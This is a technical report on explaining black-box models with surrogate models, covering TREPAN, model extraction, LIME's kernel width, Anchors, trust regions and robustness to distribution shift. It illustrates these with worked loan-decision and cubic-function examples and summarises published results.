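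TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it can generate a 22-year-old who has been in the same job for thirty years, as long as both values occur somewhere in the data. Its region is therefore a compromise between the training data and uniform sampling. However, Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real held-out examples, so the figures below don't measure how well TREPAN imitates the network on impossible combinations like this one.

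| Data | Examples | Features | Fidelity | Questions | Conditions in those questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 13 | 94.1% | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| DNA promoters | 468 | 57 | 85.7% | 9.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 64 | 92.4% | 10.0 | 36.0 |
| Congressional votes | 435 | 15 | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.8 |

On the protein-coding data, C4.5, a standard program that learns trees from the true labels, built a tree with 155 questions, while TREPAN's tree had 10. On the other three data sets, TREPAN's trees also had fewer questions than C4.5's but slightly or considerably more conditions, because one m-of-n question can contain several conditions.

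TREPAN's trees were also more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets, by between 1 and 11 percentage points, although the difference on the promoter data was not statistically significant. Imitating a network can work better than learning from the true labels because the network can label thousands of extra examples, while the smaller data sets had true labels for only a few hundred.

### More samples, and a guarantee

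*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) generates more realistic inputs by fitting a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the training data and drawing new inputs from it. One cluster might contain young applicants with short employment histories and another older applicants with long ones, so a 22-year-old with a long employment history becomes rare. Within each cluster, the features are still independent.

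The algorithm can sample directly from the part of the mixture that reaches a given node. An earlier method, born-again trees, samples from the whole distribution and discards the samples that don't reach the node. If one input in a thousand reaches a node, this method discards about 999 samples for each one it keeps. This leaves fewer samples for choosing the questions deeper in the tree, which makes those questions worse.

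Bastani and colleagues define the exact greedy tree as the one grown with unlimited samples by always choosing the question that brings the largest immediate improvement. They prove a convergence theorem for the new method: with enough samples per node, the extracted tree agrees with the exact greedy tree on as large a share of inputs as desired, with probability as close to 1 as desired. The proof assumes a bounded input distribution with a continuous density and no exact ties between questions.

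The theorem does not limit the distance between the tree and the black box, because even the exact greedy tree can be a poor approximation. For exclusive-or with all four inputs equally likely, no first question helps, so a greedy algorithm stops at a single leaf. The theorem excludes this case because the two possible questions tie. But a greedy algorithm can also miss useful combinations of features without a tie, if an irrelevant feature brings a slightly larger immediate gain.

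Bastani and colleagues tested the method on a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features, using data on 578 patients. Their trees had up to 31 nodes (15 questions and 16 leaves), the same limit as TREPAN's. At every size, they were more faithful to the forest than born-again trees and trees from CART, a standard tree-growing algorithm. The method also had higher fidelity than CART in all twelve further comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. Fidelity, measured by the F₁ score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as the maximum), was 0.900 against 0.818 for a forest trained on prostate cancer data, but 0.970 against 0.967 for one trained on skin disease data.

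Better sampling also made the trees more repeatable. The researchers extracted ten trees from the same diabetes forest and counted how many corresponding nodes had identical questions. The share was 52 percent with 2,000 samples per node and 67 percent with 20,000, compared with 22 and 25 percent for born-again trees. Even with the better method and 20,000 samples, a third of the nodes had different questions when only the random draws changed, so an auditor shouldn't read much into any single question without extracting the tree several times.

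TREPAC, a later relative of TREPAN, uses "probably approximately correct" learning to estimate how many examples and questions a tree needs. It stops when no node needs expanding, when the tree reaches a size limit, or when the error on the fitted examples falls below a preset bound. The last two rules correspond to a complexity threshold and an absolute tolerance. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) applies TREPAC to BERT-based language models in a study of gender bias.

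### Simple models in the leaves

A deeper tree is usually more faithful, but *ReasonX* (2026) finds that the number of leaves in global surrogate trees grows exponentially with depth. A tree can be kept small by making it a model-based tree, in which each leaf holds a small model, typically a linear one, instead of a constant. The broken lines that approximate x² are a one-feature version of this idea.

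*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compared four algorithms for growing model-based trees. SLIM tries every possible split, while GUIDE, MOB and CTree first use a statistical test to pick a feature and then search for the best split on it. Each simulation used 1,000 observations for fitting and 500 for testing, and was repeated 100 times.

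In one simulation, the outcome was

x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃

plus a little noise, with every feature spread evenly between −1 and 1. The last term is a smooth interaction, in which the effect of x₂ changes gradually with x₃. A linear model can't represent it, and we can work out how much that costs. Each feature has a variance of 1/3, so the three terms have variances of 1/3, 16/3 and 9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1. They add up to 20/3. A single linear model misses the last term entirely, which is 15 percent of the total, so its R² is 0.85.

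Splitting x₃ into m equal ranges, with a linear model in each, divides the variance of x₃ within a range by m² and leaves 15/m² percent of the output variance unexplained. Two leaves should therefore give an R² of 0.9625, four about 0.991 and sixteen 0.9994. The measured values fit this closely. When the black box was a linear model that included the interaction, SLIM's R² on test data was 0.963 with an average of 2.1 leaves and 0.9993 with 15.7. When it was XGBoost, which adds up many small trees, SLIM's R² was 0.963 with 2.3 leaves and 0.991 with 14.3. An analyst who can accept an R² of 0.96 needs only two leaves, and for XGBoost the next twelve add less than three percentage points.

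These trees work better when interactions are abrupt. In another simulation, four regions with a linear model in each described the outcome completely. At one typical setting, SLIM and GUIDE used exactly four leaves in every run on XGBoost. MOB and CTree tended to split on the wrong feature, so they needed many more leaves and were still less faithful. For smooth interactions, MOB and CTree were as faithful as SLIM and GUIDE and more stable. Herbinger and colleagues also suggest considering a different kind of surrogate in that case, such as an additive model that includes a few pairs of features.

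Leaf counts understate the complexity of model-based trees. With the bank's twenty features, each leaf can hold twenty weights and a constant, so a four-leaf tree can contain 84 numbers in its leaves alone. The simulations used only three or four features, and the researchers left real data for future work.

### Recent tests

*Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) compares three ways to get a readable tree from a random forest: fitting a new tree to the forest's predictions, which it calls oracle coaching; selecting the most representative tree in the forest; and building an artificial tree to represent the forest. Selecting an existing tree requires access to the forest's internals, so it is not a black-box method.

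A language model can write a global surrogate from queries alone. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict outcomes after a stroke from 25 facts about each patient. They also made copies with planted flaws, for a total of 32 models. GPT-6 Astra could submit inputs to each model and see its predictions, but not its internals. It then wrote a formula made of linear terms, terms that start to count only above a cut-off, and products of two features. For comparison, the researchers fitted a simpler formula to each model's outputs on the training patients.

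They tested both on the inputs of 7,686 patients who joined the trial after the training patients, which is close to how a hospital would use such a surrogate.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Researchers' formula |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | 128 (median) | 42 |
| R², all 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 |
| R², neural networks only | 0.941 | 0.925 |

The language model's surrogates left 2.4 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 4.1 percent for the other approach, but they used three times as many terms. We therefore can't tell from this comparison which approach is better at a given complexity, and a doctor might well prefer the shorter formula. GPT-6 Astra also wrote surrogates for two of the neural networks with access to their weights, but this made little difference. The average R² was 0.951, compared with 0.947 from queries alone.

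### When the inputs change

A surrogate can become less faithful when the mix of inputs changes, even if the black box stays the same. Suppose the two disagree on a share η of inputs. If no kind of input becomes more than c times as common as before, the new rate of disagreement is at most cη, because each disagreement counts at most c times as much. A surrogate with 99 percent fidelity will keep at least 97 percent if no kind of input becomes more than three times as common. The bound doesn't apply once inputs appear that never occurred before.

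*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example of how bad this can be, adapted here to the bank. Suppose that everyone in the data who earns over €40,000 owns a home and nobody else does. If the network uses only home ownership and the surrogate uses only income, the surrogate's fidelity is still 100 percent. If the bank then expands to a city where income and ownership are unrelated, and where half of the applicants earn over €40,000 and half own a home, fidelity falls to 50 percent. The surrogate was misleading from the start, but no test on the original inputs could have revealed it.

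*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports a milder case with Californian house prices. Eshbaugh trained a neural network and its linear surrogate on the middle 80 percent of the income distribution, where the surrogate's R² to the network was about 0.65. R² was nearly the same in the top tenth but fell to 0.29 in the bottom tenth. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to strongly non-linear behaviour by the network at low incomes, but R² could instead be lower because the network's predictions vary less in that group. The paper reports no RMSE between surrogate and network that could rule this out.

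Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, ROPE, prepares for shifts in advance by choosing the surrogate T that minimises

max E[ℓ(T(x + s), f(x + s))].

Here ℓ is the loss on one input, E averages over the original inputs x, and the maximum is taken over permitted shifts s, which change a few features by limited amounts. The exact problem can be intractable, so ROPE minimises an upper bound in which each input has its own worst shift. For linear surrogates, the algorithm repeatedly finds an approximately worst shift for an input and adjusts the weights to reduce the error under that shift. For rules, it tries a random sample of shifts and uses the worst.

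Within a fixed class of surrogates, one chosen for this protection can't match the network on the original inputs better than the best surrogate in the class, and it may match much worse. In the earlier loan example, "refuse long loans" matched the network on 90 percent of applications before the takeover and 10 percent after it. The two-leaf tree with the best worst case matches on 50 percent both times, so it is robust, but it does no better than refusing everyone and explains nothing. The best worst case rises to only 55 percent with three leaves, but reaches 100 percent with four.

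The researchers tested ROPE on three data sets: 31,000 defendants from two US states, 19,000 students from two school districts and 22,000 patients from two counties. For each, they fitted surrogates to a neural network using data from one place, then measured fidelity in both places. They compared ROPE with MUSE, an earlier method that fits rules without accounting for shifts, and with a global version of LIME that combines several local models. Each entry gives fidelity in the original place, then in the new one.

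| Surrogate | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, several models | 0.79, 0.64 | 0.68, 0.57 | 0.81, 0.69 |
| MUSE | 0.75, 0.59 | 0.66, 0.51 | 0.79, 0.61 |
| ROPE, one rule set | 0.64, 0.61 | 0.65, 0.63 | 0.73, 0.69 |
| ROPE, one rule set per cluster | 0.82, 0.77 | 0.73, 0.71 | 0.84, 0.78 |

Compared with MUSE, a single ROPE rule set lost 11, 1 and 6 percentage points in the original place and gained 2, 12 and 8 in the new one. For bail, losing 11 points to gain 2 is worthwhile only if a move is very likely. Some of the loss may come from size instead of robustness, because the researchers matched the size of MUSE's explanations to that of the collections of several models.

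Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that ROPE achieves robustness without sacrificing fidelity. This holds only for the versions that divide people into clusters and fit a separate surrogate to each. Those versions match or beat the older methods on both the original and the shifted inputs, but they give the reader several models to study. Since robustness can't raise the best possible fidelity on the original inputs, the advantage there must come from something else, such as the clusters or the fitting procedure. The experiments don't include a comparison with non-robust rule sets fitted to the same clusters, which would isolate the fidelity lost to robustness.

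If an analyst already has inputs from after the change, she can use them directly. *ShapShift* (2026) fits a tree to explain why a model's average prediction differs between two data sets. The tree accounts for changes in how many inputs reach each leaf, but not for changes in the average prediction within a leaf. Trees grown in the usual way often left too much of the difference unexplained to be useful, so ShapShift uses both data sets to choose the tree's questions, trying to keep each leaf's average prediction similar across the two.

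Even more simply, the bank can keep checking the surrogate's fidelity. This takes only queries to the network, so the bank can test the surrogate on this month's applications at once, without waiting the years it may take to learn which borrowers default. If fidelity has dropped, the bank can refit the surrogate. Robustness matters more to people who can't run these checks, such as an applicant who has only last year's printed rules.

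## How large should the neighbourhood of a local explanation be?

A local surrogate only has to imitate the black box near one query, so someone has to decide what counts as near. Suppose a bank's analyst explains a refusal by fitting a surrogate to the black box's decisions on 2,000 slightly altered copies of the application. Larger alterations could produce a different explanation, or even the opposite one.

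Suppose the black box is f(x) = x³ − x and the query is 0. The analyst spreads inputs evenly from −r to r and fits a line by least squares, which minimises the mean squared error. Because f(−x) = −f(x), the line passes through the origin, and its slope is the average of x·f(x) divided by the average of x². Over this interval x² averages r²/3 and x⁴ averages r⁴/5, so the slope is

(r⁴/5 − r²/3) / (r²/3) = 3r²/5 − 1.

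| Radius r | Slope | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.85 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 1.29 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.21 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 8.60 | 9.68 | 0.81 |

Raising x lowers the output according to the explanation with a radius of 0.5, but raises it according to the one with a radius of 2. Each line is the best one for its own region, and each gives the right direction for some changes in x. Moving x from 0 to 0.5 lowers the output by 0.375, while moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output by 6. Someone who can change x only slightly needs the slope from the smaller radius, which would mislead someone who can change x a lot.

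An absolute error tolerance narrows the choice of radius. The mean squared error at radius r is 4r⁶/175, so a limit of 0.1 on the RMSE allows any radius up to 0.87, where the fitted line has a slope of −0.55. A minimum R² is less reliable, because R² falls to zero at a radius of 1.29 and then rises towards 0.84 as the radius grows.

### LIME, step by step

LIME has no radius. Ribeiro and colleagues build an explanation in five steps.

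1. Choose features that a person can read, even if the black box uses others. For a text, each feature records whether a particular word is present. For an image, it records whether a patch of similar pixels is visible.
2. Make altered copies of the query by deleting random words or greying out random patches.
3. Query the black box on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the query and σ is the kernel width.
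5. Select K features with Lasso, a kind of regression that pushes many weights to exactly zero, then set the weights of those K features by weighted least squares.

Explaining a prediction with 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for a large image classifier. The first step limits what LIME can explain. If a black box labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of patches will explain why, because the colour is in all of them.

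The software works differently for tables of numbers, such as loan applications. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe the default version, which divides each feature into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. To make an artificial example, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from that bin. Each readable feature then records whether the example falls in the same bin as the query, so an explanation might give a weight to "income between €30,000 and €42,000". This default version samples across the whole range of the data and relies on the weights on the examples to make the result local, whereas Poyiadzi and colleagues describe LIME as sampling around the query.

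### A width is not a radius

A ball counts every input inside it equally and ignores the rest, while LIME's weights decrease with distance. An input at a distance of σ has a weight of 0.37, one at 2σ has 0.02, and none has exactly zero. If we fit a line to x³ − x with these weights, and with inputs spread evenly along the whole number line, the slope is 3σ²/2 − 1. Replacing a ball's radius with a LIME width of the same size can therefore change the sign of the slope. In this example, a ball with a radius of 1 gives −0.4, while a width of 1 gives 0.5.

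Both approaches also need a distance, which depends on the units. Suppose one application differs from the query by €500 of income and another by ten years of job tenure. If the analyst measures income in euros, the first is 50 times as far away as the second. If she measures it in thousands of euros, the second is 20 times as far away as the first. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes the dependence on units, but assumes that a typical difference in income matters as much as a typical difference in job tenure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accordingly treats locality as a modelling assumption and not just a matter of geometry. It gives the example of MAPLE, a method that fits its own ensemble of trees and uses their structure to weight the training examples.

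LIME's default distance for tables depends only on how many features fall outside the query's bins. If m of the d features do, the weight is exp(−m/(2ν²)), where ν is the width. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d), while other papers give 0.75√d. An example that falls outside the query's bins in every feature still has a weight of exp(−2/3), or 0.51, under the first formula and 0.41 under the second. The most distant examples therefore count about half as much as the nearest ones, however many features there are.

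*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) also concludes that the default is not truly local, because the width is greater than 1 whenever there are two or more features. That reasoning is incomplete, since a width is large or small only relative to the distances between inputs, but the weights support the conclusion.

### What LIME's numbers mean

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the default version's coefficients converge as the number of samples grows, and they give a formula for the limit. At very large widths, a feature's coefficient in this limit is the black box's average output when that feature is in the query's bin, minus its average output when the feature is in any other bin.

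The coefficient is the difference between the black box's average output in the query's bin and its average in the other bins, so it is not a slope. Take the black box f(x) = x, with training data spread evenly from −10 to 10. Its averages in the four bins are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. For a query at 0.1, in the third bin, the coefficient is 2.5 minus the average of the other three, or 3.3. For a query at −0.1, in the second bin, it is −3.3. The black box rises at the same rate at both points, but a user who reads the coefficients as slopes will think it rises at one and falls at the other. All queries that share the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, and crossing a bin boundary can change it abruptly.

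The coefficients also depend on the number of bins. With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, so a query in the middle bin gets a coefficient of zero. Garreau and von Luxburg show this with a linear black box of ten features, where changing the number of bins from four to five reduced every coefficient to nearly zero.

The width has no effect on these coefficients if the black box is linear. For other black boxes, it can even change their signs, as it did for one feature of a model that Garreau and von Luxburg trained on wine data.

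They also state that all coefficients vanish as the width approaches zero. This happens in their experiments because of LIME's default ridge penalty, an extra term that pulls coefficients towards zero. With twenty features, a typical sample is outside the query's bin on fifteen of them. At a width of 0.5, its weight is e⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻¹³, so the penalty far outweighs even 5,000 such samples. Least squares alone would not make all coefficients vanish, because their own formula for linear black boxes does not contain the width. With a single yes-or-no feature, for example, the least-squares line passes through the average output of each group, however little weight one group has.

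*s-LIME* (Gaudel et al., 2022) reports both effects on another wine model. At a width setting of 0.1, LIME gave every feature a coefficient of zero. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. A user might take the zeros to mean that no feature matters near the query, when the fit just had too few nearby samples.

Removing the bins from the distance does not solve the problem. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) used straight-line distance to set the weights in an earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer*. They proved that for a linear black box, each coefficient is proportional to the slope in that feature, but the constant of proportionality varies between features. For the black box 10x₁ − 10x₂, whose slopes are equally steep, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1 at a width of 1. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation while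 the first remained. They found no principled way to choose the width.

Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths, which avoid the vanishing coefficients, and consider LIME's default width satisfactory. Their advice is reasonable for a user who wants to know how the query's bins compare with the rest of the data, but finding out what a small change would do requires a different method.

### Sampling at the decision boundary

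Users of a black-box classifier may care most about where its answer changes. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, applied LIME to a random forest that separates two interlocking crescents of points. The forest's boundary is curved, so its slope varies. But LIME's boundaries for three widely separated queries had similar slopes and roughly followed the overall shape of the data.

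Their alternative, Local Surrogate, first searches in growing spheres around the query until it finds a point that the black box puts in the other class. It then samples uniformly from a ball around that point and fits the surrogate to the samples. These samples therefore lie on both sides of the nearest boundary, whereas samples from a small ball around the query might all fall on one side.

To compare the methods, Laugel and colleagues drew test points from a small ball around each query and measured the surrogate's agreement with the black box by AUC. AUC is the probability that the surrogate gives a higher score to a random point from one class than to one from the other, so random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the averages over each test set.

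| Data | LIME, default width | LIME, reduced width | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

A narrower width was almost as good as moving the samples on the crescents, but it made little difference on the four real data sets. Laugel and colleagues chose the reduced width for its performance on each data set, yet it did worse than the default on the tennis data. A more thorough search might therefore have narrowed the gap a little.

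The test also suits Local Surrogate because AUC measures how well a surrogate separates the classes, which is what Local Surrogate is designed to do, while LIME is designed to match the black box's probabilities. If the test ball is too small to reach the boundary, it contains only one class and AUC is undefined. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that their measure needs work for such small radii.

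Suppose our bank's network gives an applicant a default probability of 60 percent, far above the limit of 20 percent. Samples around her application show which small changes would raise or lower that probability. Samples around the nearest approved application show what separates approval from refusal there, which may be far from her own application. Poyiadzi and colleagues trace the differences between local methods to this choice of samples, since each way of sampling extracts different information from the black box. LORE, for instance, uses a genetic algorithm to generate examples from both classes, while PALEX replaces some of the query's values with values from real data, so the two methods estimate different quantities.

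Researchers are still developing boundary-based sampling. *ABLE* (2025), for example, builds its local models from adversarial pairs, which use inputs altered just enough to change the black box's prediction.

### Choosing the width by stability and fit

The methods in the rest of this section reverse the usual order. The user first sets a standard of fidelity, and the method then looks for the largest region that meets it.

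*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) applies this idea to LIME's kernel width. Because LIME draws random samples, two runs on the same query can give different coefficients. A wider kernel makes the coefficients more consistent across runs, since it gives substantial weight to more varied inputs, but it usually makes a straight line fit worse. The user sets a target R², such as 0.9, and OptiLIME searches for the largest width that reaches it. It then reports how often repeated runs select the same features and assign them similar coefficients.

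Visani and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts the risk of death from 79 medical features. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 points for a 49-year-old. The explanation for the 49-year-old needed a smaller width to reach the target and was less stable. Each search took over two minutes on a laptop.

OptiLIME has no formal guarantee, and it assumes that R² keeps falling as the width grows. This holds for its toy example, a curve with one feature, but not for x³ − x. With a ball instead of a kernel and a target R² of 0.8, a radius of 0.94 meets the target with a slope of −0.47, and a radius of 3.6 meets it with a slope of 6.9. Every radius above 3.6 also meets it, so there is no largest one. The same problem occurs with LIME's kernel at lower targets. For the ball, a target of 0.9 avoids the problem and gives a radius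 of 0.85, but an analyst can't know this without seeing the whole curve of R² against width.

Stability is also a weak reason to prefer a wide region, because the analyst can reduce sampling noise by making more queries. More queries don't reduce the error from fitting a line to a region where the model is curved.

### Rules that state where they apply

A linear explanation does not specify where it holds, so a reader may apply it too far from the query. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), by the researchers who created LIME, replaces the linear explanation with a rule. An anchor is a set of conditions that the query meets and under which the black box almost always gives the same answer. One anchor in the paper, for a loan model, is "if the credit score is at most 649, predict a bad loan".

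An anchor's precision is the probability that the black box gives the same answer for a random input that meets the anchor's conditions as for the query. Its coverage is the probability that a random input meets those conditions. The method looks for the anchor with the largest coverage among those whose precision is at least τ with confidence 1 − δ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. In this report's terms, the surrogate is a constant, the absolute tolerance is 5 percent disagreement, and the method chooses the region.

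The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It keeps the ten most precise candidates at each step and uses most of its queries on candidates it can't yet rank. Among the anchors it finds, it returns the one with the largest coverage. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), which studies anchors for text, reports that the default software minimises the number of conditions instead, because shorter anchors tend to cover more. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing earlier rules.

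Anchors had an average precision of 93 to 99.7 percent on new cases, across three data sets and three kinds of model. LIME explanations had an average precision of 66 to 81 percent when applied to every new case regardless of distance. But the anchors' average coverage ranged from 29 percent of cases for one loan model down to 1 percent for a neural network that predicted re-arrests.

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 students to predict a model's answers after seeing one or two explanations. The students could say "I don't know", and precision counts only the cases they answered.

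| Task and explanations seen | Precision, LIME | Precision, anchors | Answered, LIME | Answered, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Income, two | 89.9% | 87.4% | 78.5% | 62.3% |
| Re-arrest, one | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| Re-arrest, two | 72.9% | 95.8% | 63.1% | 45.4% |

After one explanation of the income model, students using LIME predicted roughly 61 percent of all cases correctly and 28 percent incorrectly. Students using an anchor predicted 43 percent correctly and made no wrong predictions. Anchors are therefore the better choice when a wrong prediction is worse than no prediction. Students also predicted faster with anchors, taking 13 seconds per prediction compared with 28.5 with LIME. But LIME matched or slightly beat anchors in two of the four rows.

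Anchors work worst near a decision boundary. The income model gave one man a 57 percent chance of earning over $50,000. His anchor had nine conditions, including his race, age range and occupation, so it applied to hardly anyone else. Our self-employed applicant, refused at 24 percent when the limit was 20, might well get a similar anchor. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such cases.

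High precision can also be too easy to reach. If the bank approved 97 percent of applications, the empty rule "approve everyone" would have 97 percent precision and full coverage. Every approved applicant would then receive an explanation with no conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues used balanced data sets, which avoids the problem. The guarantee also holds only for the distribution the method samples from.

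### The largest box on which an explanation holds

*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) starts with an existing explanation and looks for the largest box around the query in which the explanation's fidelity never falls below a threshold θ. The box has the same half-width w in every feature. Fidelity at an input is one minus the gap between the surrogate's output and the black box's.

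For the cubic, setting θ to 0.75 makes gaps of up to 0.25 acceptable. The line with slope −0.85, fitted over a radius of 0.5, stays within that gap out to 0.71. The line with slope 1.4, fitted over a radius of 2, stays within it only out to 0.10. The second line's trust region is a twentieth of the region used to fit it, a clear sign that the line does not describe the black box near the query.

A large trust region should not be the only goal, although Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest designing explanations that maximise its size while staying faithful. For the cubic and the same threshold, the line with the largest trust region has a slope of −0.25, and its region extends to 1. But the curve's slope at the query is −1, so this line greatly understates the effect of a small change in x.

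To find the box, the algorithm queries the black-box model at random points inside a candidate box. If every point passes, it tries a larger box, and if any point fails, it tries a smaller one. The simplest version samples evenly across the box. A second version picks random points and samples a cluster around each. A third does the same but shifts its queries towards the clusters where fidelity looks lowest.

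Suppose that the lowest fidelity in a box is below θ by at least a margin ε. With Q evenly spread queries, the probability of wrongly accepting the box is at most

exp(−Q·F),

where F is the share of points whose fidelity is within ε of the lowest. With 1,000 queries, the bound is about 0.00005 if F is 1 percent, but 0.90 if F is 0.01 percent. The algorithm can therefore easily miss a small pocket of bad inputs. Nobody knows F in advance, so the analyst has to estimate it from the same queries.

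In one test, the correct answer was known. Near the query, the black box had a slope of 1 in each of d features and the surrogate had a slope of 0.75, so the gap at the corner of a box with half-width w was 0.25·d·w, and the largest valid half-width was 1/d. With ten features, one version returned 0.142 instead of 0.1 when it used ten queries per box, and 0.1 when it used 10,000. Boxes shrink as features are added because small errors in each feature add up at the corners, even though real inputs may never occur there.

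On real data, LIME's explanations usually had larger trust regions than those of SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features. SHAP typically matched the black box exactly at the query but generalised less well. For one home-loan applicant, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the query, so its explanation had no trust region, whereas SHAP's did. Other applicants inside LIME's trust regions had explanations that shared 85 percent of their five most important features with the certified explanation, compared with 77 percent for applicants outside.

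Large trust regions also let an analyst reuse explanations. Dhurandhar and colleagues covered the home-loan data with less than a fifth of the queries that separate LIME explanations would have needed. To do so, they counted an applicant as covered if the most important 60 percent of her features were inside the box. Their threshold would be too loose for our bank, since it allows a surrogate to return 5 percent where the network returns 29 percent.

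### Work since 2025

Recent research has improved the fitting more than the choice of region. *Green LIME* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree about how to set the width. *Regional Explanations* (2026) calls this a significant issue, especially with many features, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) lists the width, the distance and the method of perturbation among the settings that users must still tune. In practice, people often pick a number. For example, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a width of 0.1 and 200 samples per query "to preserve locality".

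*Beyond Linear Surrogates* tests five fixed widths between 0.1 and 4, as well as LIME's default. Its method, HF-LIME, had the lowest RMSE at every width and reduced LIME's error by 65 percent on average. On a diabetes data set, at a width of 0.1, it reduced the error for a random forest from 0.072 to 0.009. As the title suggests, HF-LIME is not limited to linear surrogates, so some of this added fidelity may require a more complex explanation.

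*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) adds a guarantee for sparse linear surrogates, and this guarantee becomes stronger as the region shrinks. The theory requires about 10¹¹ samples for a census data set, but about 1,000 are enough in practice. The paper's methods did better on its own error measure with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000. Extra samples don't close that gap, because LIME's fit violates a constraint that the new methods enforce.

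The analyst still has to say which changes the explanation covers. If our applicant could realistically repay up to €5,000 of debt, the analyst could set the range for debt to €5,000 and refit the surrogate at half and twice that range. If the coefficient for debt changes sign, the applicant needs to know at what range it does so. For x³ − x, the surrogate's coefficient keeps its sign up to a radius of 1.29.

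## What is gained and lost by going from global to local?

The best straight line for x² on the interval from 0 to 1 is off by up to 0.125. On an interval of radius r = 0.1, the best line is off by at most r²/2 = 0.005. An analyst who has to explain only one such interval can therefore reduce the maximum error by a factor of 25 and still use a single line.

To explain the whole interval this way, she needs five neighbourhoods, centred on 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their best lines have slopes of 0.2, 0.6, 1, 1.4 and 1.8. Each line is the curve's chord over its interval, lowered by 0.005, so neighbouring lines meet where their intervals do. Together they form the best five-piece surrogate, which has an error of 1/(8 × 5²), again 0.005.

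Going local splits the five-piece explanation of x² into five parts, so someone with a question about one query has to read only one of them. The curve itself is no simpler, and a regulator who wants to know all of it still has to read all five. With more features, there are quickly too many parts for anyone to read. If ten features each run from 0 to 1, covering every input with cubes of radius 0.1 takes 5¹⁰ explanations, or nearly ten million.

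A reader who sees only one part also learns nothing about the rest. For example, the line for the interval from 0 to 0.2 is 0.2x − 0.005, which gives 0.195 at x = 1, where the curve's value is 1.

### When does an explanation carry over to a smaller region?

A global explanation applies to every query, but it can be much less accurate than a local one. On the interval from 0 to 0.2, the best global line, x − 1/8, has 25 times the error of the best local line (0.125 versus 0.005) and is five times as steep. On the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, its slope is right, but the line is still too high by up to 0.125.

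As noted earlier, a global explanation still counts as a local one under worst-case error and an absolute tolerance. Under a relative tolerance it may not, because better surrogates can become available as the region shrinks. Let B be a region inside A, and let e_A and e_B be the smallest worst-case errors that any candidate achieves on A and on B. A surrogate within ε of the best on A has an error of at most e_A + ε on B, so on B it is within

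ε + (e_A − e_B)

of the best. For the two intervals above, e_A − e_B is 0.125 − 0.005 = 0.12. This difference is what the analyst can gain by going local. If it is close to zero, a good global explanation is also nearly the best local one, and she can save herself the work.

Averages give much weaker protection, because the errors may cluster near the query. R² can also fall sharply when the error grows only a little. For x², the least-squares line x − 1/6 has an R² of 0.94 on the whole interval. Between 0 and 0.2, its mean squared error rises only from 0.0056 to 0.0085, but x² hardly varies in that range, so R² falls to about −59. A constant would be a far better local surrogate there, but a reader could not tell this from the global R².

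### Coverage as a third objective

Poyiadzi and colleagues treat coverage as an objective alongside fidelity and complexity. If two surrogates are equally faithful and equally simple, they prefer the one that holds over a larger region, because its reader can apply it to more cases. An analyst can also fix one of the three quantities and study how the other two interact. She can allow k non-zero weights and see how fidelity changes with the region, or set a minimum fidelity and see how complex the surrogate must become as the region grows.

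Their experiments sample 2,000 points evenly from a ball around the query. In one, the black box was a neural network that separates two half-moons of points, and the surrogate was a logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability. They compared four radii. Between the largest and the third largest, the surrogate came to match the network better, and the weight of one feature changed from positive to negative. Shrinking the ball to the smallest radius made little difference to either. An analyst could reasonably choose the largest radius below which fidelity and the weights change little.

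To see how much of this was sampling noise, they fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each on its own sample of 200 points. Average fidelity still tended to fall as the radius grew, and one weight still changed sign.

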